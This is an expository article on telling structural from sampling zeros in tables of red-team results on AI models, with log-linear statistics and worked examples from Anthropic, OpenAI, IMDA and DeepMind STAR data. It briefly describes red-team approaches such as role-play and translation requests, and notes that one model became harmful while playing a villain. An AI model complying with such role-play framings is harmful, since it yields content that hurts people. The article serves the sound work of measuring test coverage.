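# Structural and sampling zeros in red-team coverage of AI models

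## How red-team results become a table with empty cells

Red teaming an AI system means trying to make it fail, so that its developers find the failures before release or before somebody misuses them. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from military war-gaming, where one team played the enemy to expose weaknesses in a plan, to computer security, where teams simulate break-ins.

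A red team that keeps good records ends up with thousands of tests, each labeled by attributes such as the request's topic or language. Counting the tests by label produces a table in which most cells are usually empty. An empty cell may mean that the system is safe for that combination of labels, or only that nobody tested it. Statisticians classified the empty cells in survey tables decades before anyone red-teamed a chatbot, and the same classification applies to red-team data.

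### Who tests, and what they write down

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, distinguish a company's internal red teams from outside experts. They also distinguish manual testing, where a person writes the prompts, from automated testing, where a template or another AI model generates them. OpenAI has used both manual and automated testing, sometimes with human-written prompts as seeds for the generated ones.

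Groups outside the companies can be large. The *Challenge Report* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) covers an event where more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to make chatbot applications leak hidden data. The participants included security specialists, linguists and sociologists. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public contest on Gray Swan AI's platform, where almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 AI models.

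These red teamers all record fairly similar information. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI usually asks each red teamer for the prompt and the model's output (or the whole conversation), a category, a risk level on some scale, and notes on how they chose that level. Automated tools record much the same. The tool in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) stores the original prompt, the transformed version it sent, the response and a judge's verdict, and it reports a success rate for each pairing of a vulnerability with an attack.

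A record consists of text, labels and a judgement of harm. The labels make a table possible. An *attribute* is a recorded feature of a test that takes its value from a fixed list, such as topic, language, type of user or format of the request.

### What the datasets record

The best-documented early example is Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which released 38,961 attacks by 324 US-based crowdworkers, collected between November 2021 and June 2022. Each worker held an open-ended conversation with an AI assistant, usually of one to four turns, and tried to get it to produce something harmful. At every turn the interface offered two responses and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Each record holds the transcript, this rating, the worker's short description of the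 plan, automated harmlessness scores for the transcript and for the plan, the model's size and type, an anonymous worker number, and the platform that supplied the worker.

Model size and model type are proper attributes. Crossing the three sizes with the four types (a plain model and three with different safety measures) gives a table with twelve cells. All twelve have plenty of tests, from 1,151 to 17,739.

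Reviewers tagged only a random 1,000 of the 38,961 attack transcripts by topic, using a list of 20 topics. They chose "Other" so often that Ganguli and colleagues doubted whether any fixed list could be comprehensive. The dataset has no field for language or request format, so anyone who wants to count the role-plays about fraud has to label the transcripts first.

The harm ratings were also inconsistent. Three reviewers rated each of the 1,000 transcripts again, and their agreement with one another and with the original attacker had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Reducing the five-point rating to a yes or no raised kappa to 0.49.

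The large number of attacks also did not ensure variety. About 50 workers produced some 80% of them, and some workers filled in a template, repeatedly asking for an insulting term for X that starts with Y. The models were trained partly on Python code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for malicious code. In informal tests, Anthropic staff found that one kind of model would play a villain on request and become harmful in that role. The released data contains no attacks of this type.

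Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-team datasets, most of them academics. Ten reused existing datasets and inherited someone else's list of harms along with the prompts. People who built their own typically took categories from published taxonomies. One interviewee fixed 22 categories before testing, while another collected real conversations first and then sorted them into six. The same conversations could therefore produce quite different tables, depending on who chose the categories.

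Many of the interviewees use classifiers or other language models to judge the results, because there are too many for people to review. One interviewee had helped run a contest that produced more than two million chats. Another, who worked with BeaverTails, a widely used set of harmful questions, found that most of the questions described the same harmful action in different words. Of the 22 interviewees, 19 concentrated on single-turn requests, so a table of their results would have a nearly blank column for long conversations.

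### Two counts in every cell

In an invented example, a team tests a chatbot and records three attributes: the topic (fraud or weapons), the language of the harmful text (English or Thai), and the request format (a direct question, a role-play, or a request to translate the harmful text into English). One value from each attribute makes a *combination*, or *cell*, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cells.

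| Topic | Language | Direct question | Role-play | Translation into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | English | 40 tests, 3 failures | 25 tests, 6 failures | 0 tests, 0 failures |
| Fraud | Thai | 12 tests, 2 failures | 0 tests, 0 failures | 5 tests, 1 failure |
| Weapons | English | 60 tests, 0 failures | 30 tests, 2 failures | 0 tests, 0 failures |
| Weapons | Thai | 8 tests, 0 failures | 0 tests, 0 failures | 0 tests, 0 failures |

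This table combines two tables. The *test table* counts the tests in each cell, and the *failure table* counts how many of those tests produced a harmful output. The test table has five zeros. The failure table has those five and two more, because the team's direct questions about weapons produced no harmful output in either language. Someone who sees only the failure table cannot tell the cell with 60 clean tests from the cell with 8, or either from a cell with no tests.

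Some published results omit the test table. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) covers a late-2024 event at which 54 experts from nine countries looked for cultural bias in four models. It does include a table of topic by language, with five kinds of bias counted once for English and once for eight regional languages pooled. For bias about race, religion or ethnicity in English, the total is 207, of which annotators accepted 115 as biased, rejected 88 and left 4 in dispute.

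IMDA gives the success rate in that cell as 55.6% and describes it as the share "of all prompts" that led to an exploit. That description cannot be right, because participants flagged a response only when they thought they had found bias. The 207 are therefore flagged responses, and prompts that drew a harmless answer are not counted. The 55.6% measures how often annotators agreed with the person who raised the flag. A zero in such a table would be close to useless, since it could come from a thousand harmless answers or from no prompts at all. For the 2026 event, IMDA instead divided by the total number of attempts, which is the correct denominator for a failure rate.

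*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, reports both counts. Its baseline evaluation tested 21 attack scenarios 50 times each against the model gpt-oss-20b, and in three of the scenarios none of the 50 tests produced a successful attack.

### Why most cells stay empty

Twelve cells are easy to fill, but the number of cells multiplies with each added attribute. Six attributes with ten values each make a million (10⁶) cells. Ten values is a reasonable number, since Anthropic's reviewers had 20 topic tags and the red teamers in Singapore in 2026 worked in 13 languages. Each test falls in one cell, so a dataset the size of Anthropic's could fill at most 38,961 of the million cells, just under 4%, and only if no two tests fell in the same cell.

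Some would land in the same place. Suppose that N tests fall independently and evenly at random over K cells. A single test misses a given cell with probability 1 − 1/K, so all N tests miss it with that probability multiplied by itself N times. This is also the expected share of cells that stay empty:

$$\text{expected empty share} = \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{N} \approx e^{-N/K}$$

The approximation is very good when K is large. With 38,961 tests and a million cells, it gives 96.2% empty cells, so about 38,200 cells contain at least one test, and the remaining 750 or so tests fall in cells that already have one.

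More testing fills the empty cells slowly. The 1.8 million attempts of the Gray Swan contest, distributed uniformly at random over the same million cells, would still leave 16.5% of them empty. Reducing the expected number of empty cells to one would take about K ln K tests, where K is the number of cells, or 13.8 million tests here. If the table gained a seventh attribute with ten values, the 1.8 million attempts would leave 84% of it empty.

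Assuming that attempts are spread evenly is also generous. The chance that N tests all miss a cell is a convex function of the chance that one test hits it, so any uneven spread over the same cells leaves at least as many empty on average. If 80% of those 1.8 million attempts went to a fifth of the cells, the expected empty share would rise from 16.5% to about 51%. Anthropic's template-fillers suggest that real testing is uneven in roughly this way, but nobody can measure how uneven it is without the missing labels.

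The share of empty cells in a table depends on how finely it divides the attempts, as well as on the model and the testers. Crossing the contest's 22 models with its 44 target behaviours gives only 968 cells, with an average of about 1,860 attempts each. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that every model failed repeatedly on every behaviour, so this coarser failure table has no zeros. Splitting the same attempts by language, request format and length of conversation would soon produce empty cells again.

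Mostly empty tables also occur outside AI. In *Loglinear modelling of huge contingency tables*, Vinciotti and Wit (2026) analyse 69 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, with three to five possible answers to each question. The full table has 6.6 × 10³⁸ cells, and the data contain 15,014 respondents. No two respondents gave the same set of answers, so 15,014 cells hold one person each and the rest are empty. The space of possible prompts is even harder to cover because it has no fixed questionnaire. A researcher interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues called it "a giant space" that nobody will ever traverse.

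Because blank cells are this common, it helps to know why a cell is blank. In the invented table, two of the five untested cells are for translating English text into English, so they can never be filled. The other three are for role-play in Thai on either topic and for translating a Thai text about weapons. These tests are possible, but the team has none. Direct questions about weapons are a third case, with 68 tests and no failures.

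Statisticians call an empty cell a *structural zero* if its probability is exactly zero, and a *sampling zero* if its probability is above zero but it is empty by chance. *Using saturated count models for user-friendly synthesis of categorical data* (2021) gives a three-year-old attending secondary school as an example of a structural zero. The two look the same in a table, and in a table of red-team failures a zero may also mean that nobody ran a test. Anyone reading such a table needs to ask which empty cells could never be filled, which ones nobody tested, and which ones testers tried without getting a failure.

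## Structural and sampling zeros in log-linear models

The distinction between structural and sampling zeros comes from work on *log-linear models*, the standard statistical tool for tables of counts. A log-linear model writes the logarithm of each cell's expected count as a sum of effects. The expected count, m, is the average the cell would show if somebody repeated the whole data collection many times. It need not be a whole number, and it usually differs a little from the observed count, n. For a table with two attributes, the model for row i and column j is

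$$\log m_{ij} = u + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

The term u sets the general size of the counts. The row effect a_i raises or lowers every count in row i, and the column effect b_j does the same for column j. The *interaction* c_ij covers whatever the row and column effects leave unexplained. The formula has more terms than the table has cells, so analysts fix some of the terms, usually by setting every effect that involves the first row or the first column to zero.

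Rows and columns are *independent* when every c_ij is zero. Undoing the logarithm then gives the product e^u × e^(a_i) × e^(b_j), so every row spreads its counts over the columns in the same proportions. Analysts usually fit the model by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the effects that make the observed table most probable. Under independence, the fitted count for a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total. *Three Centuries of Categorical Data Analysis* (Fienberg and Rinaldo, 2006) traces this formula to Francis Galton in 1892.

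For example, in the invented red-team table, the team ran 40 direct questions and 25 role-plays in English about fraud, and 60 direct questions and 30 role-plays about weapons. If topic and format were independent, the expected number of direct questions about fraud would be 65 × 100 / 155 ≈ 41.9, close to the 40 they ran. The odds ratio is (40 × 30) / (25 × 60) = 0.8, and the interaction is its logarithm, about −0.22. The interaction would be zero if the team had split its tests between the two formats in the same proportions for both topics.

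A third attribute adds its own effects, an interaction with each of the other two, and a three-way interaction. The three-way interaction lets the link between two attributes change with the value of the third.

### An expected count of zero

A structural zero has an expected count of exactly 0, which has no logarithm, so a log-linear model cannot include that cell. A sampling zero has an expected count above 0, so the model can include its cell like any other. Sharifi Far, Papathomas and King (2019), in *Parameter Redundancy and the Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates in Log-Linear Models*, define the two kinds by their expected counts.

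Log-linear analysis commonly treats each count as a Poisson variable, the usual model for the number of times something happens. A cell with expected count m is empty with probability e^(−m), which is 61% for m = 0.5 and 5% for m = 3. Collecting more data raises m in proportion, so a sampling zero should eventually fill up, while a structural zero stays at 0 however long the study runs. Fontana, Perrone and Rapallo write in *Zero patterns in multi-way binary contingency tables with uniform margins* that sampling zeros are far more common than structural ones.

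Some authors print structural zeros differently from sampling zeros. *Conditional Inference on Tables With Structural Zeros* (2012) analyses a friendship survey in which 21 managers each picked their friends from a list of the other 20. Managers could not pick themselves, so the table shows [0] on its diagonal instead of the 0 used for sampling zeros. Junker (2007), in the lecture slides *Zero Cells*, prefers a dash, because these are cells "for which an observation cannot be made" and a number would suggest that one was made.

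Statisticians were slow to address tables with zeros. In the 1950s, William Cochran advised that expected counts should be at least 1, with few below 5, and analysts who followed him rarely met an empty cell. M. W. Birch's general theory of 1963 assumed that every count was positive. The National Halothane Study, a large American investigation of deaths after surgery, then had many patients but divided them into so many categories that many of the death counts were zero. Counts of harmful outputs in red teaming are similar, with few events spread over many cells. Yvonne Bishop and Stephen Fienberg both came to the problem through the halothane study. With Paul Holland, they wrote *Discrete Multivariate Analysis* (1975), which covers structural zeros and was for many years the standard textbook on such tables.

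### The hospital table

Lecture notes from the University of Toronto use a table of hospital admissions by sex and cause:

| | Accident | Childbirth | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 37 | 457 | 186 |
| Men | 81 | 0 | 232 |

Of the 993 patients, 313 were men and 457 were admitted for childbirth. The independence model therefore predicts 313 × 457 / 993 ≈ 144 men admitted for childbirth, which is impossible. Its predictions for the possible cells are also wrong, because the 144 men it counts under childbirth are missing from the other columns. For example, it predicts 37 men admitted for accidents, but there were 81.

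The usual measure of misfit is the likelihood-ratio statistic

$$G^2 = 2\sum n \log\frac{n}{m}$$

where the sum runs over all cells and m is the fitted count. It is zero for a perfect fit. How large it may get by chance depends on the *degrees of freedom*, the number of cells minus the number of effects the analyst had to estimate. Independence has four effects here (u, one for sex and two for cause) and six cells, so two degrees of freedom, and chance alone would push G² above 6 only about one time in twenty. The hospital table gives about 517. The test rejects independence overwhelmingly, and nearly all it has detected is that men do not give birth.

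A more useful question is whether sex and cause are unrelated *apart from* that. This is the idea of *quasi-independence*, which *The empirical discrete copula process* (2025) credits to Leo Goodman's work of 1968. The analyst lists the cells that are possible and applies the independence formula only to those:

$$\log m_{ij} = u + a_i + b_j \quad \text{for possible cells only}$$

Coons and Sullivant (2020), in *Quasi-independence models with rational maximum likelihood estimator*, mention uses as different as measuring agreement between raters and modelling system failures at nuclear plants.

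In the hospital table, dropping the impossible cell leaves five. Women admitted for childbirth are now alone in their column, so their fitted count equals the observed 457. The other four cells form an ordinary two-by-two table of 223 women and 313 men, and independence within it gives these fitted counts:

| | Accident | Childbirth | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 49.1 | 457 | 173.9 |
| Men | 68.9 | – | 244.1 |

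G² falls to 6.70, and the degrees of freedom fall from two to one because there is one fewer cell but still four effects. If the analyst only holds the cell at zero, the statistical program R prints the correct G² but the wrong degrees of freedom, two instead of one. A misfit this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time with one degree of freedom, compared with about 3.5% with two. So quasi-independence fails as well, but this failure is informative because it shows that, excluding childbirth, accidents account for a larger share of the men's admissions (26%) than of the women's (17%).

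Even when a table fits quasi-independence perfectly, its attributes are not independent in the everyday sense, because learning that a patient is a man still rules out childbirth. The fitted formula should not be applied to the dropped cell, where it would give 457 × 313 / 223, or about 641 men in childbirth.

Filling in the dropped cell sometimes makes sense. Junker describes a capture-recapture study, in which researchers trap animals twice to estimate how many there are. They catch 11 animals both times, 34 only the first time and 43 only the second. The cell for animals caught neither time has to be empty, because uncaught animals are never recorded. But those animals exist, and assuming that the two catches are independent gives an estimate of 34 × 43 / 11 ≈ 133 of them, with a standard error of about 50. Junker contrasts this with a taste test where people choose between two different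 colas. No one can prefer Cola A to itself, so an estimate for that cell would be meaningless.

A zero can be structural because of what the attributes mean or because of how people collect the data. In the second case, the event may be common but impossible to record. Estimates for untested red-team combinations rely on the same kind of assumptions as the estimate of 133 animals.

### Both kinds in one table

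Fienberg's squirrel monkey data are a standard example of a table with both structural and sampling zeros. Observers watched a colony of six monkeys and recorded each time one displayed its genitals to another. The manual for the statistics package SAS reprints the counts, with the monkeys that displayed in rows and the monkeys they displayed to in columns.

| | R | S | T | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
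| R | – | 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| S | 29 | – | 14 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| U | 2 | 3 | 1 | – | 38 | 2 |
| V | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| W | 9 | 25 | 4 | 6 | 13 | – |

The six diagonal cells are structural zeros because a monkey cannot display to itself. The other zeros are pairs that could have interacted but were not observed doing so.

Quasi-independence gives most of these pairs a positive fitted count. S displayed 93 times, and other monkeys displayed to W only three times, so the fitted count for S displaying to W is 1.65. V displayed once in the whole study, and the fitted counts for its four zeros are between 0.12 and 0.39. A sampling zero normally gets a positive fitted count because it shares its row and column effects with other cells. An expected count of 0 would fit the empty cell best on its own, but the counts in the rest of its row and column keep the fitted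 value above 0.

Monkey T never displayed, which is harder to deal with because fitting a row total of zero would require a row effect of minus infinity. The SAS manual deletes the row. *Fixed and Random Zeroes*, a Carnegie Mellon University teaching page on the same data, calls T "bashful" and treats the whole row as structural. T could have displayed, though, and another month of watching might have recorded it. The analysts removed the row because it could not contribute to the fit.

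That leaves 25 cells and ten effects, so there are 15 degrees of freedom. G² is 135.17, and anything above 25 would be suspicious, so quasi-independence clearly fails. The monkeys chose whom they displayed to. For example, U displayed to V 38 times, against a fitted count of 15.8. The Carnegie Mellon page also prints the values the program calculated for the excluded cells, including 703 displays by T to U in a colony that produced 220 displays altogether. The 703 is not a meaningful estimate, because T's whole row was excluded and no data constrain its row effect.

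### When zeros leave no estimate

T's row is the simplest case of a general problem. Some patterns of sampling zeros leave a log-linear model with no maximum likelihood estimate, meaning that no set of finite effects makes the data most probable. An empty row or column is easy to spot, but other patterns are harder to see, even in a table with only eight cells, the smallest in which they occur.

Junker's slides include this table, with three attributes X, Y and Z that take two values each:

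| | Z = 1, Y = 1 | Z = 1, Y = 2 | Z = 2, Y = 1 | Z = 2, Y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0 | 69 | 11 | 34 |
| X = 2 | 12 | 41 | 43 | 0 |

If the eight cells are the corners of a cube, the two zeros sit at opposite corners. Consider the model that has every two-way interaction and no three-way interaction:

$$\log m_{ijk} = u + a_i + b_j + d_k + (ab)_{ij} + (ad)_{ik} + (bd)_{jk}$$

Birch showed that a maximum likelihood fit must reproduce the observed totals for every pair of attributes. There are 12 such totals (for example, the total for X = 1 and Y = 1 is 0 + 11 = 11). The smallest is 11, so all are positive and nothing seems to be wrong.

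Now try to find fitted counts. Every one of them must be positive, so the first corner has to rise from 0 to some number δ. To keep the total for X = 1 and Y = 1 at 11, the cell with 11 must fall to 11 − δ. The other two neighbours of the corner must fall by δ as well, for the same reason. Each of *their* neighbours must then rise by δ to keep the remaining totals, and the opposite corner must fall by δ:

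| | Z = 1, Y = 1 | Z = 1, Y = 2 | Z = 2, Y = 1 | Z = 2, Y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | δ | 69 − δ | 11 − δ | 34 + δ |
| X = 2 | 12 − δ | 41 + δ | 43 + δ | −δ |

Every table with the right totals has this form. The first corner is positive only if δ is above zero and the last only if δ is below zero, so no δ makes both positive and the estimate does not exist.

The failure occurs only with both zeros. If the last cell had held 20 instead, its fitted count would be 20 − δ, and any δ between 0 and 11 would keep all eight cells positive. Only one of these values satisfies the model, because having no three-way interaction means that the odds ratio between X and Y is the same for both values of Z. M. S. Bartlett showed in 1935 that this condition amounts to a cubic equation in δ. Here the solution is δ ≈ 1.72, which is the fitted count for the remaining zero. The monkeys' zeros also got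 positive fitted counts.

With both zeros in place, the likelihood has no maximum. An empty cell with expected count m contributes −m to the log-likelihood, so the fit improves as m shrinks. This model can shrink the expected counts of both empty corner cells at once without changing the other six. Each iteration improves the fit slightly, and some of the effects head towards minus infinity. When Junker fitted the model in R, the program stopped after 21 iterations and reported success without a warning. The only signs of a problem were the number of iterations (a model with finite estimates took five), some odd-looking estimates and very large standard errors.

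Whether an estimate exists depends on the model as well as the data. The model in which X, Y and Z are fully independent has an estimate for this table, but it fits very poorly, with fitted counts of about 21 and 28 in the two empty corners. A model with every possible interaction reproduces each observed count exactly, so it has no estimate if even one cell is zero.

Shelby Haberman gave the general rule in the early 1970s: the estimate exists if and only if somebody can add and subtract amounts across the table so that every cell becomes positive and all the totals used by the model stay the same. The rule is easy to state and hard to check by eye. Of the 28 ways to place two zeros in a table of eight cells, Fienberg and Rinaldo count 12 that do no harm, 12 that leave a two-way total at zero, and 4 that put the zeros at opposite corners. They also work out what happens as attributes are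 added, for K yes-or-no attributes and a model with every interaction except the highest. Two zeros placed at random destroy the estimate, without emptying any of the totals, with probability

$$\frac{2^{K-1}-K}{2^K-1}$$

For three attributes this is 1/7. For ten it is 49%, and it never exceeds one half.

Checking for empty totals is less reliable in tables with more values per attribute. *Maximum likelihood estimation in log-linear models* (Fienberg and Rinaldo, 2011) reports that a 3 × 3 × 3 table, under the model with all two-way interactions, has 207 minimal patterns of zeros that destroy the estimate, of which only 27 involve an empty total. A 4 × 4 × 4 table has 113,740 such patterns, of which only 48 involve an empty total. The number of zeros is also a poor guide to whether the estimate exists. The same paper includes a 3 × 3 × 3 table whose estimate exists even though 18 of its 27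 cells are empty.

Checking that the relevant totals are positive is therefore not enough to show that an estimate exists, though people often assume it is. Vinciotti and Wit, in their paper on huge tables, state that an estimate exists if and only if these totals are all positive, but the eight-cell table is a counterexample. The statement does hold for decomposable models, a special class that includes the independence model.

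### The extended estimate

Haberman noticed that even when the effects go to infinity, the fitted counts converge to a definite limit, with zeros in some cells. He called this limit the extended maximum likelihood estimate. *Fitting log-linear models in sparse contingency tables using the eMLEloglin R package* (2016) follows this usage, calling the fit the ordinary estimate if every fitted count is positive and the extended estimate if any is zero. The extended estimate always exists, is unique for a given table and model, and reproduces the same totals that an ordinary estimate would.

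Fienberg and Rinaldo worked out how to identify the empty cells whose fitted counts go to zero, which they call *likelihood zeros*, and how to handle them. The analyst removes these cells and fits the same model to the rest, as if the removed cells were structural zeros. The degrees of freedom then need recalculating, because there are fewer cells and the data can determine fewer effects.

In the eight-cell example, the likelihood zeros are the two empty corners. Six cells remain, and the data can determine six effects, so the fitted table is identical to the observed one. This leaves no degrees of freedom for testing the model, although the ordinary count of eight cells minus seven effects would give one. The perfect fit is therefore not evidence for or against the model.

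Not every empty cell is a likelihood zero. One of Fienberg and Rinaldo's 3 × 3 × 3 tables has eight empty cells, of which six stay at zero in the extended estimate and two get positive fitted counts. The model then has 3 degrees of freedom, but standard software would report 8.

A common shortcut is to add a small number to the empty cells so that the program runs. In their 2006 paper, Fienberg and Rinaldo tried this on a 3 × 3 × 3 table with nine zeros, replacing each zero with 0.00000001. The measures of misfit were near zero, and with the 8 degrees of freedom the program assumed, the fit looked almost perfect. Any 18 positive counts would have given the same result, because the model can reproduce all 18 exactly. Junker mentions a gentler version, which adds something like 0.5 to every cell. This resembles a Bayesian analysis, in which the analyst combines the data with prior beliefs about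 the cells. It gives finite estimates, but the estimates of effects that the data cannot determine come from the prior.

Rinaldo (2006), in *Computing Maximum Likelihood Estimates in Log-Linear Models*, suggests thinking of sampling zeros as missing information, and this seems the right way to read an extended estimate. A fitted count of exactly 0 means that the data put no lower limit above 0 on the cell's expected count. It does not show that the combination cannot occur, even though the procedure treats the cell as structural. The zeros in the eight-cell table began as sampling zeros, and fitting a model does not make them structural.

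### The analyst decides which zeros are structural

In all of these examples, the decision that a zero was structural relied on information outside the counts. The hospital's 0 is structural because of the nature of childbirth. In the SAS analysis of the monkeys, one line of code replaces the count with a missing value if the active and passive monkey are the same. Two options then make the program exclude missing values as structural zeros and keep the remaining zeros as sampling zeros. Without that line, the program could not distinguish the 0 for S displaying to S from the 0 for S displaying to W.

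If the analyst doesn't choose how to treat zeros, the software's default applies. Fienberg and Rinaldo quote the SAS documentation of the time, which said that the usual log-linear analysis treated *all* zero counts as structural unless the user specified otherwise. An analyst who kept the default would have treated every unobserved combination as impossible without noticing.

Analysts may also treat sampling zeros as structural zeros for convenience. Sharifi Far and colleagues analysed lung cancer data in a table that classified people by five genetic variants and whether they had cancer. Each variant has three levels, for zero, one or two copies of the rarer form, so the table has 3⁵ × 2 = 486 cells, of which 298 are empty. In a model with main effects and two-way interactions, the data determine 59 of the 62 effects and the expected counts of 360 cells. The other 126 cells are for people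 with two copies of the rarer form at two or more of three particular variants, and the sample contained no such people. The method drops these cells, which Sharifi Far and colleagues describe as equivalent to assuming that they are structural zeros. This is a reasonable way to get a fit, but such people may well exist outside the sample. Junker has the same reservation about dropping cells this way, calling it practical but "somewhat unappealing".

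Whether a zero is structural can be arguable even for someone who knows the subject. The University of Toronto notes also include a table of the people aboard the *Titanic* by class, sex and age. The crew had 885 adults and no children, and the notes treat the two empty cells for children in the crew as structural. Whether that is right depends on whom the shipping line would hire and on the data's age cutoff for children. With so many adults in the crew, chance is an unlikely explanation for the empty cells. *The empirical discrete copula process* uses this kind of reasoning to classify some cells as structural in a table of gender, age and health concerns. Formal rules for inferring structural zeros from data also exist, but they need their own assumptions.

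Wrongly dropping a sampling zero is harder to notice than leaving a structural zero in the model. If the structural zero is left in, the model fits a count of 144 men in the maternity ward and G² exceeds 500, so the analyst will probably look for the reason. If a sampling zero is dropped, the remaining cells fit at least as well as before, and nothing in the output shows that a possible event was excluded. In the invented red-team table, the two cells for translating English into English are impossible and can safely be dropped. Role-plays in Thai also show 0 tests, but they are possible, and a program would still drop them if somebody marked them as impossible.

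## What an empty cell in red-team data can mean

The invented red team has no role-plays in Thai, perhaps because nobody on the team could improvise in the language. Calling those two cells sampling zeros may therefore be misleading, because the term implies that chance left them empty. The team also ran 60 tests of direct questions about weapons in English and recorded no failures. That zero is neither structural nor sampling. The model may have answered all 60 safely, or the judge may have overlooked a harmful answer.

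Ecologists have a similar problem. When a survey finds no birds in a wood, there may be none living there, or the observer may have come at the wrong hour. Martin, Wintle and colleagues (2005), in *Zero tolerance ecology*, therefore separated "true" zeros from "false" ones. Blasco-Moreno, Pérez-Casany and colleagues (2019), in *What does a zero mean?*, use three categories. False zeros come from observer or design errors, such as sampling in the wrong place. Random zeros come from sampling variability. Structural zeros come from ecological or evolutionary restrictions, for example when an insect avoids a plant because it prefers another host.

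In red-team data, it is safer to reserve "structural zero" for its strict statistical meaning, a probability of exactly zero. Blasco-Moreno and colleagues use the term more loosely in their study of insect damage on 475 wild plants near Barcelona. They count most of the zeros for one species, *Senecio vulgaris*, as structural because the plants have mostly withered by the time the insects appear in spring. But there could be some damage in a year when the insects hatched early. A red team using the term this way could call a cell structural because the model normally refuses such requests, even though a cleverer prompt might succeed.

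The ecologists' category of false zeros also combines two problems that need different remedies. Somebody has to run new tests if the plan left out a combination, or reread the existing outputs if the judge missed a harmful one.

### Five cases and how to check them

Separating these problems gives five cases:

| What happened | Which count is zero | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The combination cannot occur (*structural zero*) | Tests | Try to write one test that fits every label, and find that the labels contradict each other |
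| The combination is possible, but the plan never called for it (*zero by design*) | Tests | Search the plan, the instructions and the test software for any route to the cell |
| The plan could have produced a test there, but did not (*sampling zero*) | Tests | Work out how many tests the plan should have put in the cell |
| Testers tried it and no failure occurred | Failures | Confirm that the cell contains tests, and have people reread the outputs |
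| A failure occurred and the judge did not record it (*missed failure*) | Failures | Find the harmful output by rereading |

People can disagree about whether labels contradict each other, so classifying a cell as a structural zero needs its own procedure. Checking for a sampling zero is mostly arithmetic. If a plan draws N combinations at random, and each draw has probability s of landing in a cell, the cell's expected count is Ns. A cell with an expected count of two stays empty about 14% of the time. A cell with an expected count of twenty is almost never empty, so chance is unlikely to explain a zero there.

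Many teams let testers choose what to try, so they have no such shares, but they can estimate them roughly from similar cells. In the invented table, 20 of the 120 direct questions were in Thai. If role-plays had the same share of Thai, the chance that all 55 would be in English is (5/6)⁵⁵, or about 1 in 23,000. Something about the team or its plan must have kept testers from trying role-plays in Thai. The lack of translation tests on Thai texts about weapons is less suspicious. The team ran only five translation tests, all about fraud, and 8 of its 20 direct questions in Thai were about weapons. With the same split, the chance that all five translations would be about fraud is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so this cell could well be a sampling zero.

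Sometimes a plan includes a combination that the team cannot test, for example because no one on the team speaks Thai. More tests by the same people would not fill that cell, so it should be counted as a zero by design rather than a zero by chance. Zeros should therefore be classified using the plan the team carried out, even if the original plan was broader.

### STAR's empty cluster

Google DeepMind's *STAR* project (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) had an unusually explicit plan. In January 2024, 225 red teamers attacked a proprietary language model in 8,360 English dialogues. The instructions for each dialogue came from a template with up to five parameters. Software randomly chose the safety rule to break, how aggressive to be, a use case such as information search and, for rules about hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. The red teamers chose the topic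 themselves.

The demographic groups include some clear zeros by design. The plan had four race labels and three gender labels, but it combined race only with "female" and "male", so the four combinations of a race with "non-binary" received no assigned attacks, even though stereotypes about non-binary Asian people, for instance, are possible. The plan did call for attacks on Asian men and Hispanic men, but the project collected fewer than planned because it could not recruit enough people from those groups to judge the dialogues.

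Weidinger and colleagues then compared STAR with three other collections: Anthropic's 2022 attacks, a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, and real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. They took at most 4,000 dialogues from each, placed similar dialogues near each other on a map, and divided the map into twenty clusters. Four of the clusters looked like this:

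| Cluster | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 1,013 | 140 | 45 | 65 |
| Math | 1 | 7 | 359 | 70 |
| Image analysis, software | 0 | 1 | 11 | 426 |
| Unable to respond | 0 | 1 | 1 | 168 |
| All twenty clusters | 3,976 | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,165 |

The cluster for image analysis and software has 438 of the 14,791 dialogues. If cluster and collection were independent, STAR would have about 118 of them (438 × 3,976 / 14,791). A cell with an expected count of 118 would be empty by chance about once in 10⁵¹ times.

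Nearly all of that 118 comes from the users' conversations, though, and users were not trying to do what red teamers do. The three red-team collections together have only 12 dialogues in this cluster. Based on these alone, STAR would have an expected count of 4.1 and about a 2% chance of being empty. Chance is still a poor explanation, but it is more plausible than when the users' conversations are included.

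The zero is not structural either, because the users' 426 conversations show that people do talk to AI models about these things. The test plan is the likely cause. STAR did not permit uploads, so its red teamers could not show the model an image. They could choose software as a topic, but they were told to pick one on which the chatbot might break the assigned rule, and few people given a rule about hate speech will think of debugging. The cell therefore seems to combine a zero by design, for images, with a topic that the plan allowed but made very unlikely.

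This table has several limitations. The clusters were not categories in anyone's plan, and using thirty clusters would have put the boundaries elsewhere. The comparison also used less than half of STAR's dialogues. If the full set contained five dialogues about images or software, a random sample of this size would miss all five about 4% of the time, so the full set could contain a few such dialogues.

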